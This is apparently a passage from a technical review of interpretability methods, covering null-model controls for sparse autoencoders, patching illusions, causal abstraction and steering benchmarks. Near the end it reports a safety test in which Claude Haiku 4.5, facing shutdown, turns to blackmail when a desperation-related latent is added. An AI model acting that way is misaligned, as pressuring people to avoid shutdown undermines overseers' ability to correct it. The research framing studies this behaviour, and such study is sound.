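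Fixing the length of labels avoids having to count concepts. If a unit responds to two unrelated things, its label has to cover both within that length, so it will predict less well than the label of a unit with one theme. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that current scores don't account for label length.

The test passages should include many firings and near misses, but each passage should be weighted by how common its kind is in ordinary text, or the score will hide false alarms. Researchers should also write labels from one kind of text and test them on others, including the jailbreaks and gibberish that testingthewaters suggested. They should report separate results for the units that contribute most to the model's activity.

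The same score would work for parameter components, with causal importance in place of activation. For a block of directions that covers a curve, the judge would have to predict several numbers instead of one.

A unit's effect needs a separate score, for which the judge uses a label to predict which words become more likely when the unit fires. The "string" neuron would score much higher on this than on the test of what triggers it.

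## Whether the methods also find features where none were learned

A high score for a label means little unless we know what score the same procedure gives when there is nothing to find. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotional situations, because the analysis tested a great many spots without correcting for the few that would pass by chance.

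Méloux and colleagues retell this story in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) because they think interpretability has a similar problem. Suppose someone checks 32,000 latents for a correlation with positive film reviews, and accepts any result that chance would produce at most 5% of the time. About 1,600 latents should pass even if none has anything to do with reviews. A stricter threshold fixes this, but it doesn't help when a network that had learned nothing would also give a result far better than chance. Ruling that out requires a comparison with a null model, such as the same network with random weights.

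Méloux and colleagues turn the comparison into a standard statistical test. They analyze many random networks in the same way as the real one and compute

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

If a trained network does better than all 20 random networks it is compared with, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. In one trial, linear probes trained on BERT's activations to tell positive film reviews from negative ones did much better than guessing at every layer. But they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes trained on the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A random network still gives each word its own vector, so a probe can learn which words tend to appear in negative reviews.

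The choice of null model matters, because each one answers a different question.

| Null model | What a result that beats it depends on |
|---|---|
| All weights random | training |
| Trained token embeddings, random layers above them | what the trained layers add to the embeddings |
| One block reset to random weights | that block |
| Activations rotated at random | the particular axes, such as single neurons |
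| Shuffled labels | a real link between the activations and the labels |

In Pythia-160M, a probe could predict the latitude and longitude of places from the token embeddings alone, with an R² of about 0.45. When the layers had random weights, R² fell to about 0.38 by the end of the network. Trained layers did clearly better by that point, but most of the geographic information was already in the embeddings.

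### Dictionaries for random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this with sparse autoencoders. They used several versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One version was the ordinary trained model. Another had random numbers in every weight matrix, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. A third kept the trained embeddings and randomized the rest, and a fourth had the model's weights from before training. As a further control, they kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

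They trained dictionaries on each version, had a language model label 100 latents from each dictionary, and scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while scores for the fresh-noise control were close to chance. The dictionaries also reconstructed the activations of the trained and random versions about equally well. In the smallest models, labels for the random versions scored noticeably lower, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in their one-layer model. So the scores can distinguish trained networks from random ones, but they did this worst in large models, where researchers most need the distinction.

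The fresh-noise control suggests the cause is that an ordinary random network gives a word the same starting vector each time it appears. A latent can therefore fire on "cat" and nothing else, and the label "the word cat" will predict when it fires very well, even though the network has learned nothing about cats.

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for why random networks have activations that suit a sparse autoencoder. The first is that the text and its embeddings already have sparse structure, and random layers preserve it. Suppose an input is a sum of a few feature directions, z₁d₁ + z₂d₂. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂). The directions change, but the same few features are active at the same strengths, so a sparse autoencoder can still find them. The second explanation is that random layers create sparse structure themselves. When the researchers passed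 unstructured random inputs or word embeddings through a small random network, the outputs were easier to rebuild from a few latents than the inputs were. The experiments don't show which explanation matters more in a transformer.

There is some evidence from chess that random networks pass on structure already in their input. Heap and colleagues cite a study in which dictionaries found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. Chess input may contain less of this ready-made structure, because a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, needn't be rare in the way that a word like "serendipitous" is.

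Other measures do distinguish trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's strongest activations were spread over different tokens. A latent that fires only on "cat" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has 3 bits.

| Version of the model | Label scores in the largest model | Spread over tokens |
|---|---|---|
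| Trained | well above chance | rises in later layers |
| Random weights | about the same | low, with no such rise |
| Fresh noise for each token | near chance | high throughout |

Noise also produces a wide spread, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of abstract features. Only the combination of a wide spread and a label that still predicts the latent seems to require training.

Retraining the dictionary also distinguishes a trained GPT-2 from one with random weights. Far fewer latents recur from run to run in the random network, although Gerasimov and colleagues found that the labels of those latents can still score highly. Recurrence may be low because GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and their dictionaries had only 16,384 latents, too few to give each token its own. If a random network contains little except token identities, each run may learn a different selection or mixture of them.

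### Known features that dictionaries miss

A method can also fail when there are features to find. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this with artificial activations. They chose 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation by adding up about 20 of them at varying strengths. They gave their dictionaries matching settings, with 3,200 latents and 20 used at a time, which researchers can't do for a real model because they don't know the right numbers.

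In the more realistic version, some features were up to 20,000 times as common as others. All four dictionary designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9%, and nearly all of those were among the most common.

Much of the gap between 71% and 9% arises because some features are active far more often than others. With the range of frequencies the researchers used, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activations, so a dictionary containing only those features can reconstruct more than half of the data.

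That can't be the full explanation, because the gap was even wider when every feature was equally common. The same three designs then explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features; BatchTopK found 3. This happens because wrong directions can reconstruct the data well if there are enough of them. For any vector in 100 dimensions, the closest of 3,200 random directions typically has a cosine similarity to it of about 0.35. Using that direction removes about 12% of the squared error, and 20 such steps leave only about 8%. A simple encoder can't search this carefully, but it can evidently still explain much of the variance with wrong directions.

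TopK recovered 99.9% of the equally common features, so the task was possible and the other designs converged on a different solution. Conjecture's early success with artificial data also came on an easier problem, which had twice as many features as dimensions rather than 32 times as many.

In Korznikov and colleagues' data, features occur independently of one another, which is unrealistic. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger test with correlated and hierarchical features and saw the same disconnect between reconstruction and the quality of the latents. They describe the test as a lower bound, because a design that fails when the features are straight directions by construction is unlikely to work in a real model. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tests the benchmarks themselves, using dictionaries with random or shuffled weights and a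 perfect dictionary made from the true features as controls. A good benchmark should rank the perfect dictionary highest and the random ones lowest.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues asked how much a dictionary needs to learn in order to score well. They trained ordinary dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B, along with three kinds that were partly random.

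In the frozen-decoder version, the directions that latents write to stay random, and only the encoder learns. If this version matches an ordinary dictionary on some test, that test gives no evidence that the ordinary dictionary's directions are right. In the frozen-encoder version, the directions that latents read stay random, so training can adjust a latent's threshold but not the direction it responds to. In the soft-frozen version, the writing directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The researchers added this version after noticing that an ordinary dictionary reached most of its accuracy in the first 5% of training, when most of its directions had hardly moved.

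The table gives average results for one layer and the BatchTopK design. "Probing" means using the single best latent to recognize a concept, where guessing would score 0.5. "Editing" means changing latents so that, for example, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
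| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Labels for the soft-frozen latents scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for labels of ordinary latents. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current tests can't confirm that a dictionary has learned meaningful features.

The claims about labels and probing are right. Both depend mainly on when a latent fires, so a dictionary with random writing directions can do nearly as well as an ordinary one. The claim about editing is weaker. The editing score averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing should score about 0.5. The frozen decoder scores only 0.05 above that baseline, while the trained dictionary scores 0.22 above it.

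Only the soft-frozen dictionary matches the ordinary trained one on editing, and it is much less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a true feature has practically no chance of lying within the permitted range of any latent's starting direction. But a latent can learn something about a feature without pointing straight at it. A random starting direction is almost at right angles to any given feature, so a latent can combine 0.8 of its starting direction with 0.6 of the feature and stay within the permitted range at unit length, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Its cosine similarity with the feature is then about 0.6, compared with about 0.02 typically for two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions. The soft-frozen dictionary may do well because it has learned much of what the ordinary one has.

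The trained dictionaries also did significantly better in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the two kinds perform equally well, because there were only three training runs of each. The researchers call the study a critique of evaluation and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

### A standard from a real task

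One way to get a known answer in a real model is to pick a task people already understand. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 should complete with "Mary". Earlier work had shown that the model relies on which name appears once, which appears twice, and which comes first.

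Makelov and colleagues built a supervised dictionary from these three properties. To find the direction for Mary as the recipient, they averaged the activations over all sentences in which Mary is the recipient and subtracted the average over all sentences. To make the model treat John as the recipient instead, they subtracted Mary's direction and added John's. They then checked whether the model predicted the same word as it did when they inserted the activation from a real sentence with the names changed. In a 2024 version of the paper, the two predictions matched more than 80% of the time.

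This gives a standard for ordinary dictionaries, which have to make the same edit by removing one latent and adding another. The researchers also measured how much of the activation each edit replaced, because a dictionary with one latent for every combination of names and order could otherwise pass by swapping the entire activation.

Dictionaries trained with the original L1 penalty did markedly worse than the supervised dictionary. TopK dictionaries came close to it, especially when the researchers chose the best latents for each edit and ignored the latents' labels. A dictionary with a frozen random decoder did significantly worse than a normally trained one, so this test can detect learning that probing mostly misses.

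The good results, though, are for dictionaries trained on the task's own sentences, whereas people usually train dictionaries on general text. In the 2024 version, changing fewer than 32 latents in dictionaries trained on general web text often had no noticeable effect, and these dictionaries did no better than task dictionaries with random decoders. They were older L1 dictionaries, and newer designs might do better. The approach also requires someone to identify the relevant properties beforehand, which is feasible for sentences built from a template but much harder for something like deception.

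### Fake latents as a check on discoveries

Researchers often start with a property they care about and search a dictionary for latents related to it. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, limits false discoveries in such a search with a statistical method called knockoffs. For each latent, one generates a fake twin that has the same correlations with the other latents but is random in every other respect. In particular, nobody consults the property when making it. One then fits a model that predicts the property from the real and fake latents together, and computes for each pair

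W = (size of the real latent's weight) − (size of the fake latent's weight)

If a latent has no connection with the property, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are flukes. For a 10% target, one picks the lowest cutoff t at which

(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

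Enkhbayar applied this method to the 512 most active latents in a dictionary for Pythia-70M, using film reviews labeled positive or negative. It selected 129 latents. By the formula, at most 11 latents could have had equally strong negative values, and we should expect no more than about 13 of the 129 selections to be false.

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the latents carry real information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because a real latent for Arabic script should also fail a test about film reviews. The guarantee also depends on how well the fake latents imitate the real ones. Enkhbayar generated them from a bell-shaped distribution, which is a poor fit for latents that are usually zero.

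Knockoffs address the problem of running too many tests, which was the original point of the dead salmon study, but they don't show that the network learned a feature or uses it. A latent for the word "terrible" in a network with random weights could pass the knockoff test, because the word does predict bad reviews.

### Which control a claim should pass

One reasonable reply to these results is that equal scores for learned and random latents show a weakness in the test and aren't evidence against the learned latents. Heap and colleagues say that dictionaries for trained models may still capture learned computation.

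The other reply is that structure in the data may be what the network uses. A trained model surely uses the fact that a token is "cat", so a latent for "cat" can be one of its features even though a random network has a similar latent. Comparison with a random network tests whether training produced a unit, not whether later layers use it.

The right control depends on the claim. Someone who says that a latent shows what a model has learned should run the whole procedure again on a copy of the model with trained embeddings and random layers. They should compare their latent with the best ones from that second dictionary, not the average ones, since researchers usually pick their examples from thousands. If the claim is that a dictionary has found the right directions, it should clearly beat a dictionary trained with a frozen decoder. A claim that certain latents track a property needs a correction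 for the number of latents searched, and then a test on fresh text. None of these controls shows that the model uses a latent. To show that, researchers have to change the latent in the trained model and compare the effect with that of an equally large change along random directions.

The same applies to neurons. Tigges and colleagues compared them with random directions in a trained model, which tests whether neurons are better units than other directions, but not whether their labels describe anything the model learned in training. Labeling the neurons in a copy of the model with random weights would test that.

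It is fair to object that some of this takes a lot of compute. Each of Korznikov and colleagues' dictionaries took about 12 hours to train on one GPU, so the 20 null dictionaries needed for a p-value below 0.05 would take ten days. But one or two null dictionaries would be enough to reveal an overlap as large as the one in the biggest Pythia model.

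## What changing a feature inside the network shows

Ablation, steering and patching all change a unit in a trained model, but each tests a different claim about it.

Suppose a model answers "Paris" whenever the activations of two units add up to more than 1, and each unit is at 2 when the question is about the capital of France. Ablating either unit leaves the total at 2, so the answer stays the same, but ablating both changes it. Raising either unit to 2 on a question about Italy makes the model answer "Paris". Each unit is therefore sufficient for the answer, but neither is necessary.

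Ablation tests whether the model needs a unit on a given input. Real models have backups like the one in this example, so an ablation that changes nothing is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the unit. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. Other researchers have found components that are normally inactive but take over when an earlier one is ablated.

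Steering tests whether adding a direction to a model's activations is enough to produce an effect. If it is, later layers respond to that direction at that strength. But the activations may never change that way without intervention.

Patching tests whether a unit carries the difference between two inputs, using values that the model itself produced. To patch along a direction v of length 1, one reads v on a source input and a base input and computes

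patched activation = base activation + (source reading − base reading) × v

The rest of the base activation stays the same. Both readings are real, but the model may never produce this combination on any text.

### A patch that works for the wrong reason

Suppose a network has a layer with two coordinates and outputs the second. The first coordinate is 2 when some concept is present and 0 when it isn't, but no later computation uses it. The second is 0 on every real input. The source activation, with the concept present, is (2, 0), and the base activation, without it, is (0, 0). The output is 0 for both, so the concept doesn't affect the output.

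If we now patch along the diagonal, v = (0.71, 0.71), the source reading is 1.41 and the base reading is 0, so the patch adds 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71), or (1, 1).

| What one patches | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| The first coordinate | (2, 0) | 0 |
| The second coordinate | (0, 0) | 0 |
| The diagonal | (1, 1) | 1 |
| The whole vector | (2, 0) | 0 |

Changing a network's activations along a single direction can wrongly suggest that this direction carries a concept to the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. It can occur when the direction combines a disconnected direction, which varies with the concept but doesn't affect the output, with a dormant one, which could affect the output but normally doesn't vary.

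Researchers usually search for a direction rather than pick one by hand. A common method, distributed alignment search (DAS), uses gradient descent to adjust a direction until patching along it has the desired effect. This search will find the diagonal if no other direction works better. MLP layers have many disconnected directions that the search can use. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP layer's 3,072 neurons write to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of neuron activity are disconnected.

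Makelov and colleagues found a case in the task about Mary and John, where GPT-2 must end the sentence with the name that has appeared only once. Earlier work had shown that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to pick the other name. The MLP layer between the two groups of heads had seemed to contribute almost nothing. The researchers patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name the patch removed, with 100% meaning that the model has no preference on average.

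| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Direction found in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing the whole MLP layer's activation slightly strengthened the preference for the right answer, yet changing one direction inside it removed nearly half of that preference. Most of this effect depended on the disconnected part of the direction, as in the two-coordinate example. In the residual stream, replacing the whole activation and changing a single direction both reduced the preference. The researchers also found a direction there without DAS, by working out which one would most shift the later heads' attention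 between the two names. Changing it reduced the preference by 111.5%, slightly reversing it.

The same arithmetic may explain why a small edit to one weight matrix can change a model's answer about a fact even when other tests suggest that the matrix doesn't store that fact. The edit could work by creating a path through a dormant direction, so its success is poor evidence about where the model stores the fact.

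### What survives of the objection

Some of the researchers behind DAS disagreed with the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) point out that the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers. They would call that a failed search, having reached about 85% in a study of another model. They also distrust the measure of preference, because a drop in the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the preference without changing any answers.

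GPT-2 starts with a much stronger preference than that, about 33 to 1, and removing 46.7% of it leaves about 6.5 to 1. That is a large change, but the model still nearly always gives the right name. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that several components often share a signal, and that three components with this much effect would together flip the answer.

Wu and colleagues make a stronger argument against a second experiment, on facts such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris. The search trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction that made the model give the source's answer would pass this test, but it would probably fail on any other fact.

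Wu and colleagues' most technical argument is that the test for illusions also rejects good directions. They use a small network from the original paper, in which the first and third hidden units copy the input, the second stays at zero, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The third unit plainly carries the signal. With an input of 1 and a source input of 5, patching the third unit changes the output from 1 to 5. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output. When Wu and colleagues patch with only the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), the output is only 1.8, so the good direction looks illusory.

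But this result depends on the length of the remainder. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, gives an output of 5, so the third unit passes. The illusory direction, halfway between the first two units, then passes too. This network has a single output, so only one direction in its hidden layer affects the output, and both remainders point along it. The example therefore can't show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues had already noted that the distinction between good and illusory directions is artificial in this network, because rotating the hidden layer swaps them.

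Wu and colleagues are right about the general point that nothing prevents ordinary inputs from producing activity along disconnected directions, so a faithful representation will usually have a disconnected part. The good direction in GPT-2's residual stream has one too, but removing that part has little effect.

When they repeated the search for name order, they got almost the same results, flipping about 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. They concluded that the MLP activations carry hardly any information about name order. So the two groups largely agree about GPT-2, but there is still a practical risk that a search can find a direction that changes the output in a layer that normally contributes nothing.

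Patching the whole layer is an easy check, though it could miss a layer in which two real signals cancel. Makelov and colleagues think cancellation is unlikely to be the general explanation, since they expect to find such directions in every MLP layer between two communicating components.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

A patch is more informative if the researcher predicts the exact answer it should produce. Causal abstraction is a formal way of doing this. The researcher writes down an algorithm, matches its variables to parts of the network, and checks whether changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching part.

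Suppose the algorithm adds three numbers by computing S = a + b and then S + c. The base input is 1, 2, 3 and the source input is 4, 5, 6. If the algorithm takes S from the source and c from the base, it gives 9 + 3 = 12. To test whether the network works the same way, researchers copy the part thought to hold S from the source run into the base run. This is called an interchange intervention. An answer of 12 supports the match between the network and the algorithm. An answer of 6 would mean that the patch had no effect, and 15 would mean that it carried the whole sum rather than S. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such tests that give the predicted answer.

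DAS first rotates the activations, so S can lie along any direction instead of in a particular set of neurons, or in a plane for circular features like the ones in GPT-2. A rotation is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a linear map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens if researchers may use any reversible function instead.

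They proved that almost any network can then match any algorithm. The proof needs fairly weak assumptions, chiefly that different inputs produce different activations and that some activation leads to each possible output. A flexible enough function can then identify the input from its activation, compute S, and after the swap produce an activation that leads to the required answer. The network itself doesn't have to do the addition, because the function does it.

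In practice, Sutter and colleagues used flexible maps to reach 100% accuracy on the task about Mary and John in language models with random weights. They also matched the task's algorithm to the smallest Pythia models, which can't do the task. In a smaller network that tests whether pairs of objects are equal, the first layer seemed to fit the algorithm best with linear maps, but this pattern disappeared with more powerful maps.

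A high interchange accuracy is therefore evidence about the network only if the map is too simple to produce that accuracy on its own, so interpreting the result depends on an assumption about the map's form. The usual assumption is that the map is linear. This is sensible because later layers begin by taking dot products, but Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. They found that simpler maps sufficed as training went on, so it would help to report how complex a map each result needed and how complex a map a random network needed. Requiring a linear map also doesn't prevent the patching illusion, which arises along a straight direction.

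### One direction, four behaviours

Steering can test whether features are linear. If a direction stands for one feature, adding more of it should give more of the same behaviour, and adding two directions should give both behaviours. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found exceptions to both predictions. He trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, when added at four different strengths. He also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated third.

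Hewitt built these vectors to do this, so they don't show how often a direction found by other means would behave this way. He says that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better, and he sees no reason to consider dictionary directions or differences between average activations more natural than his vectors. That last claim seems too hasty, because a latent's direction comes from activations the model produced on ordinary text, while a direction found by searching for an effect may be one the model never uses, as in the patching illusion. Hewitt accepts that some directions may really be linear.

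His result still limits what a single steering experiment can show. A latent labeled "sarcasm" may make the text sarcastic at one strength but not at half or twice that strength. Researchers need to test several strengths, including those the latent reaches on ordinary text.

### Latents that track a property without affecting it

A trained dictionary may contain latents that have no effect on the network's output, because training rewards a latent for helping to rebuild activations, whether or not later layers use it. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) looked for such latents in small transformers trained on artificial languages with known rules.

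One language consisted of arithmetic expressions with the operator written first. To continue such an expression correctly, a model has to track how many more parts the expression needs. A dictionary trained on the first of the model's two blocks had a latent that fired when exactly one more part was needed. The researchers gave the model unfinished expressions and held this latent at zero, at its largest observed value, or at the negative of that value. Four of the expressions needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more parts, and the model added exactly that many at every setting.

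Another latent fired only on adjectives in a simple version of English. Holding it at each of ten values hardly changed the proportion of adjectives in the model's sentences. The proportions of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech didn't change either, as they should have if the latent affected the word after the adjective. The share of grammatical sentences also stayed the same.

These latents had a clear meaning but failed tests of both necessity and sufficiency. The model must keep some kind of count to write valid expressions, and it presumably reads the count from other parts of the activation, making the latent a by-product. The models were tiny and learned only artificial languages, however, and many dictionary latents in models trained on ordinary text do affect the output, including the one for Arabic script. Menon and colleagues propose adding a term to the dictionary's training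 that rewards latents for affecting the output. In early trials, this often produced latents that were understandable and did affect the output.

### Choosing latents for steering

The best-known evidence against dictionaries as tools for steering comes from *AxBench* (2025), one of the two comparisons that Peng and colleagues discuss. It takes 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope latents and uses a language model to generate training and test material for each. Each method is then tested on whether it can make a Gemma 2 model write about a concept while following an unrelated instruction. A judge scores the text from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: whether it includes the concept, whether it follows the instruction, and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a text that gets 0 on any of them gets 0 overall.

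On the benchmark, asking the model to include the concept scored highest, and the latents did worse than a direction made by subtracting average activations. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that the benchmark used the wrong latents. A latent's label describes the text on which it fires, which can be a poor guide to the effect of increasing its activation.

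Two separate scores measure what activates a latent and how it affects the output. Multiplying the latent's output direction by the unembedding matrix gives the 20 words it most directly promotes. The input score is the share of the latent's strongest triggers that are among those words. The output score measures how probable the highest-ranked of the 20 words becomes when the latent is added after the neutral prompt "In my experience," at ten times the activation of the most active latent.

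A latent in layer 8 of a Gemma model had an input score of 0.82 for the word "primary" and an output score close to zero. Turning it up had no effect at first, then made the model write "school school school", as if the last word it had read were "primary". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81 for "hair". Turning it up to the right strength made the model write about a girl with messy hair. Few latents scored highly on both measures. High input scores typically appeared in the first half of the model, and high output scores in the last third.

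Dropping latents with low output scores roughly doubled how often the model produced the expected words. That is partly built in, because both measures count the same 20 words. The benchmark is a better test, since it has its own judge. These are the scores for the larger Gemma model:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| LoRA, a form of fine-tuning | 0.60 | 0.58 |
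| ReFT-r1, a single trained direction | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Difference of average activations | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Latents, as *AxBench* reported | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Latents, Arad and colleagues, unfiltered | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Latents, Arad and colleagues, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.47 |

The abstract's claim of a two- to threefold improvement is about right relative to the scores in *AxBench*. But relative to Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered latents, filtering raised the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31, so the rest of the gain must come from other differences in how they steered. The filtered averages also seem to leave out concepts whose latents failed the filter, while the other methods were tested on all 500. Choosing latents by their effect therefore closes much of the gap with trained methods, but not with prompting.

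Two later papers also defend dictionaries. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) used text from Stack Exchange forums and concluded that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing latents by how well their activity matches a behaviour works poorly. Other latents that point in a similar direction to a probe for the behaviour can steer about as well, which makes sense if the dictionary has split one feature into several latents.

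### Looking at what a latent feeds into

A latent with a low output score may still affect the model's output. Latents in the middle layers scored low on both of Arad and colleagues' measures, and many of them probably act on later units rather than directly on words.

In May 2026, Anthropic described two latents in the middle of a Claude model that both fired on the word "green" in coding contexts and directly promoted words for green. Both were active when someone asked the model for the colour of grass, but only one of them, when suppressed, changed the answer from green to red.

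The researchers then used virtual weights, adjusted for how often latents are active together on real text, to find the later latents most strongly connected to each of the two. The latent that mattered was connected to latents for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other was connected to latents for the six-digit colour codes used in web pages, so they then asked the model for the code for green. Suppressing this second latent changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

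That success is more convincing than most steering results because the researchers used the connections to decide where to look for the effect. It also shows how misleading one ablation can be, since the second latent seemed uninvolved when tested only on the question about grass.

Anthropic repeated the comparison with ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, suppressing one latent affected the answer to a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the latents by how likely each was to have this effect. A score of 0 means the right latent always came first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

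| Information about each latent | Average rank of the right one |
|---|---|
| Texts on which it fires | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With only the triggering texts, the model did little better than chance, although the researchers had chosen the groups to be hard. The connections helped, but 0.355 is still far from reliable, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary. The method has already been useful in a safety test. In the test, Claude Haiku 4.5 discovers that someone plans to shut it down, and it has material it could use to blackmail that person. Of several latents related to desperation, only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. Only that latent made the model resort to blackmail when added.

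### Steering with neurons

One can also steer a model without a dictionary, by adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose neurons for a behaviour. The selection used the passages that made each neuron fire, its automated description and the words its output promotes. It therefore drew on both inputs and outputs, an approach that Arad and colleagues' results support. In open models, these neurons steered behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

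The same neurons were less impressive at detecting harmful text. They did better than keyword or similarity searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Steering and detection rely on different parts of a neuron, so a neuron need not be equally good at both.

The steering result removes a practical objection to neurons, but it is weak evidence that they are the units of the network. A neuron normally adds its output vector only when its input weights and gate activate it. Steering adds the vector regardless, so it tests only the vector's direction. To compare neurons with dictionaries more fairly, researchers would need to steer towards the same concepts in the same model and choose neurons and latents by the same rule.

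### Which interventions would be enough

Calling a unit causally real should mean that the model itself uses the unit in the way researchers describe. No single experiment establishes this, but several together could.

The researcher should first state which outputs the unit affects and on what kinds of input, then run every test on inputs that weren't used to find the unit. On ordinary text where the unit is active, ablating it should damage those outputs more than equally large changes along random directions do. If ablation has no effect, the researcher should look for backup components and ablate them along with the unit before rejecting it. Steering should produce the stated effect across the unit's normal range of activation.

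Patching the unit should change the network's answer to the one predicted, not just make the original answer less likely. Patching the whole layer should have a similar effect, or the researcher should be able to explain what cancels it. The patched activations should resemble ones that occur on real text. If the researcher used a map to find the unit, the same procedure should fail on a network with random weights. Finally, the units that supposedly take input from the patched unit should respond to the change. Checking this requires following the effect through the circuit.

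The name-order direction in GPT-2's residual stream meets more of these conditions than most units do. Patching it flips about three quarters of the answers. Patching the whole stream also works, as does patching another direction calculated from the later heads that read the signal. Patching the direction in the MLP layer has a measurable effect on the same sentences, but the effect disappears when the rest of the layer is patched too.

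Passing all these tests wouldn't make a unit the only correct one. For example, the name-order direction could be the combined output of several attention heads, and intervening on either the heads or the direction could succeed.

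## Explaining one feature through the weights beneath it

Interventions can show that a network uses a unit without showing how the network computes it. Researchers have to read the weights to find that out. The most complete explanation of this kind is still the one that OpenAI researchers gave in 2020 and 2021 for ten neurons that detect curves.

### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

InceptionV1 classifies photographs. It applies the same neurons at every position in the image, so the connection between two neurons is a small grid of weights, with one weight for each relative position. In layer 3b, ten neurons respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each neuron to a different orientation.

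*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Some concern what makes the neurons fire. When the researchers adjusted an image to make one of the neurons fire as strongly as possible, the result was always a curve. When they rotated a photograph that activated one detector, that detector gradually stopped firing and the one for the next orientation started.

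*Curve Detectors* examines one of the ten neurons in more depth. Many of the images that activated it most strongly were clocks, so someone who looked only at those might have called it a clock detector. Cammarata sorted over 800 images by hand without seeing the activations, and nearly all the strong activations came from curves at the right orientation. Simple drawings of curves activated the neuron even more strongly than photographs, up to 24 standard deviations above the average. Drawings of angles activated it less.

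The neuron's weak activations match curves less closely. It fires at 11% of positions, usually weakly and on images that Cammarata had not labeled as curves. If each image is weighted by how strongly it activates the neuron, clear and imperfect curves make up 55% of the total. The researchers attribute much of the rest to faint curves that Cammarata had missed.

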